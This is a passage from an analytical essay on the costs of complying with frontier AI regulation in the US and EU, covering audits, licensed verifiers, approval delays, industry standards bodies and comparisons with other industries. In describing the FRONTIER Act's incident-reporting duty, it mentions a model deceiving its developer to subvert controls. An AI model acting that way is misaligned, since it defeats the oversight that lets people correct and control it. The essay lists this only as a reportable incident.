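An earlier exercise allows some comparison between language models' estimates of compliance time and an official one. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. It expected between zero and 15 respondents, who would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) divided those hours among 15 companies, or 333 each, and asked three language models to estimate the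 hours for the first year. ChatGPT gave 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

Rinehart concluded from this and two California privacy rules that official projections may be too low. The evidence for the BIS rule is weak, since one model's estimate was below the official figure and another's was only 14% above it. The official figure is also uncertain. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to respond, so its total implies an average of at least 333 hours per company. With five respondents, the average would be 1,000 hours, close to Claude's answer.

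Other evidence on the same rule is no firmer. Three industry groups told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also cites the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who expected the rule to cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year, or roughly 2,900 to 4,100 hours at $200 an hour. But government paperwork estimates have erred in both directions. A 2018 federal review of 200 estimates found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart called his own figures "heroic" and fairly described them as a gut check.

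### A European estimate that includes testing

In *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models, estimated the cost of complying with a demanding draft of the EU AI Act from the European Parliament. It interviewed experts, used audit prices from industries such as medical devices, and counted only the work the draft would add to what companies already did.

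For most model sizes, the largest compliance cost in the memo was five people spending three months on extra internal tests, at San Francisco salaries. The memo lengthened the testing time by a third for each tenfold increase in compute. It added outside evaluators at $3,000 a day, with a growing chance that the model would fail and need a second evaluation, and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

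| Training compute | Added compliance cost | Total investment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 | €1.03 million | €457 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

The memo called these costs negligible. Its figures also illustrate the critics' point about fixed costs, because compute grows a hundredfold from the top of the table to the bottom, while compliance costs grow by only 72%. As a share of costs, compliance is 19 times as large for the smallest developer as for the largest.

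The shares are low partly because they are measured against "total investment", which counts the full purchase price of the chips, even though the developer still owns them when training ends. The memo justifies this by arguing that capital is the bottleneck and that cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough to rent. Epoch AI's method counts only the cost of energy and of the part of the hardware's life that training used up. On that basis, GPT-4's training run cost $41 million, a figure that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes from Epoch's database. The same compliance bill is then 2.7% of the training cost instead of 0.22%. For a model at the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, it is about 5% if the training cost is reduced in proportion to the number of operations.

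Estimates for the rules now in force are even scarcer. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists costs to state agencies. A third study, *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart 2025), estimated that a different bill, on automated decisions, would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. That bill would have covered almost any business that used software to make important decisions about people, so the estimate is of little use for estimating frontier developers' costs.

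*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that the EU's code of practice requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code doesn't estimate what this costs. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, it says only that handling systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the European Commission promises signatories a "reduced administrative burden". The burden is reduced compared with proving compliance in some other way, not compared with having no law.

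### What training costs now

The cost of the most expensive known training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data up to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier*. Starting from $41 million, that means roughly $400 million in 2023 dollars. A 2024 Epoch AI study of 45 frontier models had found costs growing 2.4-fold a year, which would have meant an eighteenfold rise by July 2026. Growth may have slowed to about a doubling each year, or developers may be disclosing less about their largest runs.

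For the question of who can afford to comply, the price of the smallest covered run matters more than the price of the largest. *SB 53 FAQs* reports expert estimates that a run at California's threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. A developer that rents can work out its own figure:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed per second × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

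*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI article, applies this formula to two Chinese companies. The chips have a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If a developer achieves 30% of that speed and pays $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations take 94 million chip-hours and cost $187 million. Newer chips, cheaper electricity or less precise arithmetic lower the cost. The smallest run that an American law covers therefore costs somewhere between $80 million and $190 million, depending on the hardware.

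### The arithmetic, and a bill ten times larger

The upper end of Claude's estimate, 2,800 hours, would cost $560,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. The total would fall to $158,000 at the blended rate of $56.40 that California used in its official estimate for one of its privacy rules, and rise to $1.1 million at the $395 that Rinehart quotes for outside engineers.

All the estimates are uncertain, and the hours leave out testing and security, so a fair test is to multiply the bill by ten. The extra $5 million would pay about eleven specialists for a year at the highest salary in the Future Society's memo, a plausible size for a new testing and security team.

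| Cost of the training run | Compliance at $560,000 | Compliance at $5.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5.6% | 56% |
| $100 million | 0.56% | 5.6% |
| $400 million | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| $1 billion | 0.056% | 0.56% |

The conclusion still holds for the largest developers. Even the larger bill is about 1% of one big run, and nobody would cancel a $400 million project over it. The conclusion is weaker at $100 million, where a cost of 5.6% is about what a developer might lose to a failed week or two of training. That is bearable but no longer negligible. The $10 million developer could afford only the smaller bill.

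None of the American laws covers that last developer, because $10 million does not buy 10^26 operations. The small-share argument therefore holds in the United States largely because the thresholds are so high. It is weaker in Europe, where a training run at the threshold may cost $10 million to $20 million.

### Choosing the base

Critics can make compliance look expensive by comparing its cost with that of the final training run, while defenders can make it look small by comparing it with revenue. The choice makes a large difference. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

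| Developer and base | Amount | At $560,000 | At $5.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2024, final runs | $480 million | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI 2024, all research compute | $5 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| MiniMax, final runs | $32 million | 1.8% | 18% |
| MiniMax, all research compute | $141 million | 0.4% | 4% |
| Z.ai, final runs | $27 million | 2.1% | 21% |
| Z.ai, all research compute | $216 million | 0.3% | 2.6% |
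| Anthropic first half of 2026, research and development | $9.74 billion | 0.006% | 0.06% |
| Anthropic first half of 2026, revenue | $16.3 billion | 0.003% | 0.03% |

R&D World reports the research figure, and Nolan (2026) reports the revenue in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Compute and infrastructure alone cost the company $8.9 billion in those six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

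MiniMax's share varies by a factor of four depending on the base. The difference between companies is much larger, and MiniMax's burden is heavier than OpenAI's on every base. American laws would not have covered either Chinese company, because at the prices Denain and Wu assume, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would have cost more than either company spent on all its final training runs combined.

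The choice of base also matters for firms that are catching up. Denain and Wu suggest that a follower can learn from the leaders what works, skip many of the experiments and replicate a result for a fraction of the original cost. They found mixed support for this, since MiniMax fits the pattern but Z.ai does not. If the suggestion is right, a follower's research budget shrinks but its compliance bill does not, so compliance costs become a larger share of the broader base for the firms that keep the market competitive.

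Current profits are useless as a base for a business decision. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to reported accounts discussed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, nearly five times its revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's share price rose, and that its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion. In the third quarter, Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was about $1.8 billion, or 11% of its $16.8 billion revenue. A compliance bill of $5.6 million is 0.3% of that quarter's operating profit.

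For a start-up, the share of staff time spent on compliance may be the most useful measure of the burden. If each employee works 2,000 hours a year, 2,800 hours is 7% of all staff time in a company of 20 people and 0.03% in a company of 5,000. In the smaller company, much of that time would have to come from the few people who understand the model. American firms spend an average of 1.34% of their labour costs on regulatory tasks of all kinds, according to a study by Trebbi and Zhang. A start-up that could raise $100 million for compute could hire someone to do most of the compliance work, but its founders would still have to read the documents they signed.

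### Testing, security and overlapping laws

Whether testing and security count as compliance costs depends on what a law requires. SB 53 sets no safety standard, so a developer has some control over the cost. A law that required developers to prove their models safe would be more expensive to comply with.

Buhl and colleagues describe what such a proof, called a safety case, would involve. A developer might have to show that its model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. It would need tests of dangerous abilities, expert consultations, reports from outside teams that tried to break the model, and forecasts of how users might improve it after release. It would also have to keep the argument up to date. Buhl and colleagues judge that these costs "seem bearable" because only a handful of fairly well-resourced companies build frontier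 systems, but they give no calculation. That reason would no longer hold if a threshold came to cover dozens of companies.

Several laws at once raise the cost by less than their number suggests. Let F be the cost of complying with the first law, n the number of laws, and s the share of the work that each further law makes the developer do again. Then

total cost = F × (1 + s × (n − 1))

Complying with four sets of rules, in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, costs about $900,000 in total if F is $560,000 and a fifth of the work is new for each set after the first. If all of the work is new each time, the total is $2.24 million. The lower figure is more accurate for the American laws, because CSIS found that they share core duties.

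The remaining duplication is in details such as reporting deadlines and forms. The EU code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death, and the American states have their own deadlines and agencies. A developer can meet the strictest deadline everywhere, but it still needs someone who knows which form to send to which agency. Illinois goes further and requires yearly outside audits of large developers, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

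KPMG also lists a fee under which large developers pay a pro rata share of a state's cost of running its law. If a state divided that cost equally among the companies, the fee would be a fixed cost. If it divided the cost in proportion to revenue, the companies with the most revenue would pay most of it.

Investors in start-ups are more critical of overlapping laws. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that state bills like those in California and New York impose complex and costly administrative processes far beyond the states' borders. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act share part of this concern, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists avoiding a patchwork of state rules among the bill's aims. But the bill would require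 audits that California does not, so a large developer might save on duplication and still pay more in total.

Fortune's opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) reports that compliance cost PerceptIn more than $344,000 per deployment project, more than double its research and development costs, and that the company later went out of business. The case is good evidence that compliance can overwhelm a small firm. But the piece blames the large number of state laws on matters such as hiring tools and high-risk systems, and covered-model clauses do not apply to companies like PerceptIn. In New York, for instance, a company that only uses, hosts or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes.

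### How a small share can still deter a firm

Compliance cost as an average share of training cost describes what a typical developer pays. But competition depends on firms deciding whether to enter, and these firms, like the $10 million challenger in the SB 1047 example, weigh the cost of compliance against their expected profit.

Suppose investors are considering 200 projects that cost $100 million each, with expected profits spread evenly from a loss of $50 million to a gain of $50 million. Without the law, the 100 projects expected to make money go ahead. A compliance cost of $560,000 per project would stop about one of those 100, and a cost of $5.6 million would stop about 11.

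Now suppose that competition has narrowed expected profits to between a $5 million loss and a $5 million gain. Compliance still costs 0.56% as much as the training run, but it now stops five or six projects, and the larger bill stops all 50. A burden ratio that is harmless in one market can therefore determine whether projects go ahead in another.

The projects that disappear are those with the lowest expected profits, but the loss can still be large because customers gain from competition in ways that an entrant's profit does not measure. Suppose an entrant expects to earn only $300,000 but would force a leader with $10 billion in annual sales to cut prices by 1%. The leader's customers would save $100 million a year. Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* raises this concern when it warns that the fixed costs of the EU's AI Act will discourage new firms.

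However, nobody can forecast a frontier model's earnings to within half a percent. A founder who expects to earn anywhere from nothing to a billion dollars would not abandon the project over $560,000 in compliance costs. A deterrent effect is more plausible at $5.6 million, or when investors have set a firm limit.

### Compute as the main barrier

Defenders reply that compute keeps out far more firms than compliance does. *SB 53 FAQs* makes this argument, noting that a training run at the threshold is already too expensive for an early-stage start-up. The leading developers have committed far larger sums. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, and the company has raised $141 billion from investors.

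One way to compare the two barriers is to calculate how long an entrant would have to wait for falling compute prices to save it as much as repeal of the law would. If the price of compute falls by 30% a year, a developer with a $100 million training run saves $560,000 by waiting about six days, or $5.6 million by waiting two months. A six-day delay is small compared with the ordinary uncertainties of building a model, but a two-month delay could put a firm behind its competitors.

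The reply shows that repealing these laws would not bring in many new frontier developers. The laws could still harm the few that have already raised the money, because those firms must pay for compliance on top of training. The reply also does not apply to a covered rival whose method needs much less compute.

Spending on compute gives a developer a better model to sell. The Future Society argues that spending on compliance is also an investment, because it improves a company's reputation and opens business markets. That is plausible for a newcomer that a bank's purchasing department has never heard of, but less plausible for a company the bank already uses.

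### Whether AI will do the compliance work

Rinehart's estimates of hours assume that people do the work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI systems will be able to do much of it cheaply. They describe themselves as generally on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, which makes their agreement more interesting.

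O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to be able to follow changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, write transparency reports, train staff and correspond with regulators. Some technical work could also be automated, including attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of dangerous abilities, but physical tasks such as guarding a data centre could not. The law professor Paul Ohm has predicted that automation will bring compliance costs close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain.

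If AI cut the $560,000 compliance cost by 80%, compliance would fall from 5.6% to 1.1% of the cost of a $10 million training run, and from 0.056% to 0.011% of a $1 billion run. Both developers would save $448,000, but that is a much larger share of the smaller developer's training cost. If compliance actually costs $5.6 million, and the other $5 million or so goes to testing and security work that AI cannot do, the same saving would cut the total by only 8%.

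O'Keefe and Frazier also propose an "automatability trigger", under which a regulation would take effect only once AI had brought the cost of compliance below a set level. They argue that this would ease the worry that rules favour large firms. However, the rule would not apply until then, and the delay might come just as new AI abilities were appearing. A regulator would also have to measure the cost of compliance well enough to know when it had fallen below the set level, and existing estimates for the same law differ several-fold.

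The benefit to entrants depends on who has the tools. A leading developer can use a new model for its own compliance work before selling access to it, while a start-up may have to buy the service from the company it hopes to displace. That would be a small expense at the prices AI companies charge for ordinary office work, but the start-up would also be showing a rival its unreleased test results and security plans. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

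## Audits, approval and standards written by industry

Most of the costs estimated so far are for paperwork, the mildest requirement a law can impose. A law can also require developers to report accidents, open their records to an outsider, or wait for permission before releasing a model. Two laws that apply to the same developers and models can therefore affect entrants very differently. Writing a safety plan takes staff time, but a start-up that has to wait for permission spends money for months with nothing to sell.

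| Duty | What a newcomer pays for | Delay to release | Main uncertainty | Does the cost grow with the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a plan | Lawyers and engineers | None, if written during training | Minimum content | Barely |
| Reporting incidents | Monitoring, staff on call | None | Which events count | Partly, with users and models |
| Yearly compliance audit | Auditor's fee, record-keeping | Usually none | How strictly the auditor reads the plan | Partly, with the promises to check |
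| Assessment of whether the plan is good enough | A larger fee, constant access for outsiders | None, unless the assessor finds an imminent danger | The assessor's judgment | Mostly, with the scale of operations |
| Approval before release | Tests, application, months of waiting | Weeks or months | Whether and when the regulator agrees | The wait barely does |

### Plans and incident reports

The cost of a plan is mostly fixed, and a newcomer cannot know how much a regulator will require. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A developer that finishes its framework before the requirements are set may have to rewrite it.

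Incident reporting grows somewhat with the business, since a company with ten models and a hundred million users will have more to report than a start-up with one model and a thousand users. Some incidents are also hard to detect without researchers, and start-ups have few of them. For example, the FRONTIER Act's list includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside a planned test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Another weakness of the duty is that a company of any size will find less to report if it looks less carefully.

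### A yearly audit

The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly audit for developers in the middle size tier and above, but the auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own framework. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill. He compares the check to a professor glancing at an essay to confirm that it answers the question, which is much quicker than judging whether its argument is sound. Auditors must show basic competence but do not need a federal licence, which should keep auditors plentiful and audit prices low.

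The audit fee will depend partly on how much the developer has promised. An auditor has more to check in a framework with a hundred commitments than in one with thirty, so a newcomer can keep its audit cheap by promising little beyond the legal minimum. This helps entrants but penalises companies that promise more than the law requires.

A first audit costs more than a repeat, because the auditor has to learn how the company works and the company has to organise its records. If the first audit costs $500,000 and later ones $250,000, a newcomer pays twice as much as a company being audited again in the year it joins the middle tier. But by then it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so $500,000 is at most about 0.15% of its average annual spending on AI.

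### Licensed verifiers

For its top tier, the FRONTIER Act requires licensed assessors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Under Secretary would license IVOs and set their minimum qualifications, and each very large developer would choose its own IVO from those licensed.

An IVO would examine the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, and could see unredacted records at any time. According to King, it would report every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

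The IVO assesses whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That could favour a popular incumbent, because an IVO might credit a model that a billion people will use with larger benefits than an equally good model from a challenger. But wide use also gives more people a chance to misuse the model. The bill doesn't specify how to weigh these two effects, or whether a second model that does much the same as the first adds any benefit.

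A shortage of verifiers is the most obvious way this system could protect established firms. Suppose three organisations get licences and each has staff for two clients. If five very large developers sign contracts in the first year, the sixth company to reach the top tier can take the last place, but the seventh will have no verifier. At the bill's maximum daily fine, the seventh could owe about $90 million after three months for a single violation, because other companies had already booked every verifier. A sensible regulator would probably give it more time, but its investors couldn't rely on that.

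A shortage of verifiers is plausible at first, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Stricter independence rules would reduce the number who can become verifiers quickly. King expects former engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and experts from government safety institutes to fill the gap. The bill would also let an IVO subcontract specialised work, so one expert in biological weapons could serve several verifiers.

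Verifiers' experience could also favor the leading laboratories. A verifier that has worked with them for three years will have built its methods around their models. A challenger with an unusual design would have to pay for the verifier to learn it, and might wait longer for a decision.

King thinks competition will improve the service, since no developer wants a slow, expensive or incompetent verifier. But competition could also encourage verifiers to be lenient, and the largest clients would have the most influence because losing them would hurt a verifier most. The threat of losing a licence is one check on this. Another is the yearly report on the verification market and its independence that the bill requires the Comptroller General to send to Congress.

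These risks affect only a few companies. Even if verification cost $20 million a year, it would be at most 0.6% of what a company must spend on AI to reach the top tier. Every challenger below the threshold avoids the cost while the leaders pay it, so the bill's heaviest duty gives most rivals an advantage.

King's proposed amendment would change that by putting a developer in the top tier if it passes either the revenue or the spending threshold. He wants to cover a research company that spends over $10 billion before it earns anything. Read literally, the amendment would also cover any company with more than $5 billion in revenue that trained one frontier model. The hypothetical bank with a single $150 million model would go straight from basic duties to an IVO. Lowering or removing the revenue requirement for the biggest spenders would cover the research company but not the bank.

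Public money could lower the cost of verification for everyone. King wants Congress to invest in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation so it can supply shared testing methods. New verifiers could then start work without inventing their own tests, which would also ease the shortage of verifiers. An earlier draft of the bill authorised $100 million a year for the centre.

### Approval and the cost of waiting

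Approval goes further than assessment, because a developer may not sell its model until a regulator agrees. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a scheme for AI, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would first need authorisation. It would have to supply details of the model, a timetable, forecasts of its abilities and proof of security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The model could go on sale only after the regulator had checked the results.

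The tests cost money, but for an entrant the wait may cost far more:

cost of delay = months of waiting × (monthly profit with the new model − monthly profit without it)

Suppose an incumbent earns $450 million a month with its old model and would earn $500 million with its new one, so each month spent waiting for a review costs it $50 million. A start-up would earn $20 million a month with its first model and loses $10 million a month until then, so each month costs it $30 million. The incumbent loses more, but it stays profitable. If the start-up has $60 million in the bank, a three-month review uses up half of that and a six-month review uses all of it. The three-month delay costs the start-up $90 million, about 160 times the $560,000 estimate for a year's paperwork.

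Refusal is also more dangerous for a company with one product. If the regulator rejects one application in five, that company has a 20% chance of having nothing to sell. A company with three applications has a 0.8% chance of losing all of them, if the decisions are independent.

An equal wait for approval would not by itself let one developer overtake another, but waits may differ. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies drug regulation, argued in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that approval can favour older and larger producers even when no industry controls the regulator. Caution is enough to cause this, because an official who would be blamed for a disaster has good reason to look longest at applicants without a track record. A company on its tenth application also knows what the reviewers want. Both advantages can arise without dishonesty, so rules against conflicts of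 interest would not remove them.

*Certified Safe* lists the burden of regulation among the five major challenges for its scheme, and several of its recommendations would help entrants. It calls for agencies and companies to look for ways to cut that burden before approval begins, and for better filters than a compute threshold, so that fewer safe models need approval. It also recommends strong information and personnel security at the regulator, partly to protect competition. A start-up whose main asset is a better training method has the most to lose if an official leaks it. The call for better evaluation techniques may help newcomers most, since a regulator with a reliable test has less need to rely on an applicant's reputation. A firm deadline for decisions would also help, because investors could estimate how many months of cash a start-up needs.

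### The Senate proposal and emergency orders

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed letting the government block the release of certain AI models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This power is weaker than an approval requirement because a developer could release a model unless the government objected. The developer could also challenge the government's decision in federal court. The bill would cover models with the most advanced capabilities and create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks.

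A second Reuters story, republished by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), describes a proposal that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. If the final bill left this open, courts would probably look at what other developers do. The leading developers' practices would then become the legal standard, and an entrant with a different approach would have to show that its approach was just as safe.

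Senate talks on the proposal had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the committee could take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the new Congress in January. President Trump had already suggested that existing powers were sufficient. In the House, 26 members formed an AI safety caucus on 19 November, but its legislative work is still to come, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*.

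The FRONTIER Act contains a similar power for emergencies, and this one covers frontier developers of every size. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

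If a final order immediately followed a provisional one, the start-up in the example would lose four and a half months, at a cost of $135 million. But such orders should be rare. If the chance of one is 1%, the expected cost is $1.35 million, compared with $90 million for a three-month review that is certain to happen. A power to block therefore deters entry much less than a duty to seek approval, as long as the government rarely uses it and explains what would prompt an order.

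### A voluntary review with secret criteria

The White House has created a milder form of review that does poorly on the second condition. Under an August 2026 framework, developers can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework, including its thresholds. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it.

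The framework reportedly covers only closed models. That could help open-weight developers, who avoid the wait, or hurt them if customers come to prefer models that look "government-approved". Open-weight developers do not know whether they could submit a model for review. The scheme is voluntary, so Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, overstates it when he calls it "de facto licensing". But large customers could give it some of the force of licensing by refusing to buy models that have not been reviewed. An entrant would then need a review without any public rules on how to get one.

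### Standards from the leading laboratories

The leading laboratories are also preparing their own rules. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had proposed an equivalent of FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

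Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have tentatively named their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. A Chinese-language account by 李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the body would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Three competitors would then in effect write a covered-model clause, though they have not set out the body's enforcement powers.

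Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Laboratories that write a standard could tilt it in their own favour without meaning to. They will naturally choose tests they already run, which cost them almost nothing extra, while a rival has to build the same tests. They might also require a particular method when it would be enough to require a result. For example, a rule that model weights must stay in the developer's own data centre would shut out a start-up that rents its chips, even if the rented centre were just as secure.

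Control over auditors would also give the body power. If it certified only a few, it could create the shortage described above, and its founders would probably have contracts with them before anyone else did. A private standard could also gain legal force. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to incorporate widely accepted industry approaches in their frameworks, and there would be a good argument that a standard followed by three market leaders is widely accepted.

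The plan's initial scope weakens the cartel charge. According to 李, the first round of evaluations would probably not cover Meta and many open-source developers, so the standards would at first burden mainly the founders. But the standards could apply to the other developers later, once their models were good enough, and by then the founders would have made the main choices. The terms of membership have not been settled.

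Other critics fear that the companies will write standards that are too weak. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. A weak standard is bad for safety but is unlikely to keep competitors out. However, the same standard could be too strict in some parts and too weak in others, if the founding companies were strict where they are already strong and lenient where improvement would be expensive.

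Shared standards can also save entrants a lot of money. Suppose a good set of tests for dangerous abilities costs $4 million to design and $400,000 to run. A newcomer that can use a published set pays $400,000 instead of $4.4 million. The leaders save much less because they have already designed their own. The newcomer gets this benefit only if it can obtain the tests on fair terms. Some tests for biological weapons are too dangerous to publish, so the standards body would have to give outsiders the same access to them as its founders have.

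OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* makes a related case for the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia is to develop open specifications for outside assessors. Companies could reuse evidence from these assessments when different organisations build the model, the infrastructure and the application. A start-up on rented servers, for example, could rely on its supplier's security assessment instead of paying for another. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the project, but the start-up would still save money.

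An open process answers part of Gomez's complaint. The American National Standards Institute's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites industry, government, academics and civil society to work on a consensus standard for frontier AI. Anyone with a stake can take part, which makes it harder to write a rule in secret. But this doesn't give everyone equal influence, because attending meetings for months takes staff whom a large company can spare more easily than a start-up can.

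Several groups would let AI companies contribute to standards but not decide them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends adding government and civil society to a standards process that AI executives offered to the G7 leaders. In a coalition letter to the Senate, ARI and other groups (2026) ask for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. In ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a regulator would draw on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and could never lower a standard once it was in force. That would stop leading developers from lobbying for weaker rules, but it would also preserve requirements that had stopped being useful. Each new entrant would have to pay to meet those requirements, which the leading developers would have met years earlier.

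## What other industries show about rules and firm size

No published study measures whether a covered-model clause keeps developers out of the market. The American laws have been in force for less than a year or not at all, and EU enforcement began only in August 2026. More time may not answer the question, because there are so few developers to count. Suppose four new companies would cross a compute threshold in a normal year and a law cut that to two. If arrivals are random, about 24% of years without the law would also have two or fewer, so one year's count could not show even that the law had halved entry.

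Economists can detect much smaller effects in industries where a rule covers thousands or millions of firms. They have measured how compliance costs vary with firm size, how many products a costly rule removes from the market, and what firms do to stay below a legal threshold.

### Compliance costs by firm size

Among American firms, those with about 500 employees spend the largest share of their payroll on compliance. Trebbi and Zhang, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated the share by working out which tasks in each occupation concern regulation and combining the results with pay data:

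compliance share = pay for tasks that concern regulation ÷ total pay

The pay data come from a survey of about 1.2 million establishments between 2002 and 2014, according to a summary for the Cato Institute by Trebbi, Zhang and their co-author Michael Simkovic. The share of payroll spent on compliance is 47% higher at mid-sized firms than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. For example, if mid-sized firms spend 2%, the smallest spend about 1.4% and the largest about 1.7%.

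Trebbi and his co-authors attribute the peak to two causes. Many rules exempt small firms, and large firms save money by giving compliance work to specialists. A mid-sized firm has lost the exemptions but is too small for the savings. They also tested whether regulators enforce the rules more strictly against firms of some sizes, and found that this did not explain the peak.

The method infers compliance work from occupations, so it can miss some of that work at very small firms, such as when a start-up's engineer also writes the legal filings. As a partial check, the economists examined 14 million job advertisements and found that mid-sized firms asked for more compliance skills than small or large ones did for the same occupation. The estimate also excludes fees for outside lawyers, the initial cost of learning the rules, and investments that firms abandon because of them. It combines all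 regulation, so it cannot show the effect of any one law.

A single duty without an exemption can weigh most on the smallest firms. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, requires listed companies to report on their internal controls, meaning the checks that keep their accounts accurate. An outside auditor must examine those controls. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces government figures on median audit fees as a share of revenue:

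| Stock-market value | 2003 | 2004, firms filing reports on their controls |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | 0.64% | 1.14% |
| $75–250 million | 0.29% | 0.56% |
| $250–500 million | 0.18% | 0.40% |
| Over $1 billion | 0.07% | 0.13% |

The share roughly doubled for firms of every size, but the increase was 0.5 percentage points for the smallest group and 0.06 for the largest. The Act probably did not cause all of the increase, because fees also rose, to 0.79%, at the smallest firms that filed no such report.

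### Website vendors and apps under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018 and applies to all firms that process the personal data of EU residents. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites in 2018, using a connection that made them look like a French user. They recorded which outside vendors each site used for jobs such as placing advertisements, hosting video and counting visitors.

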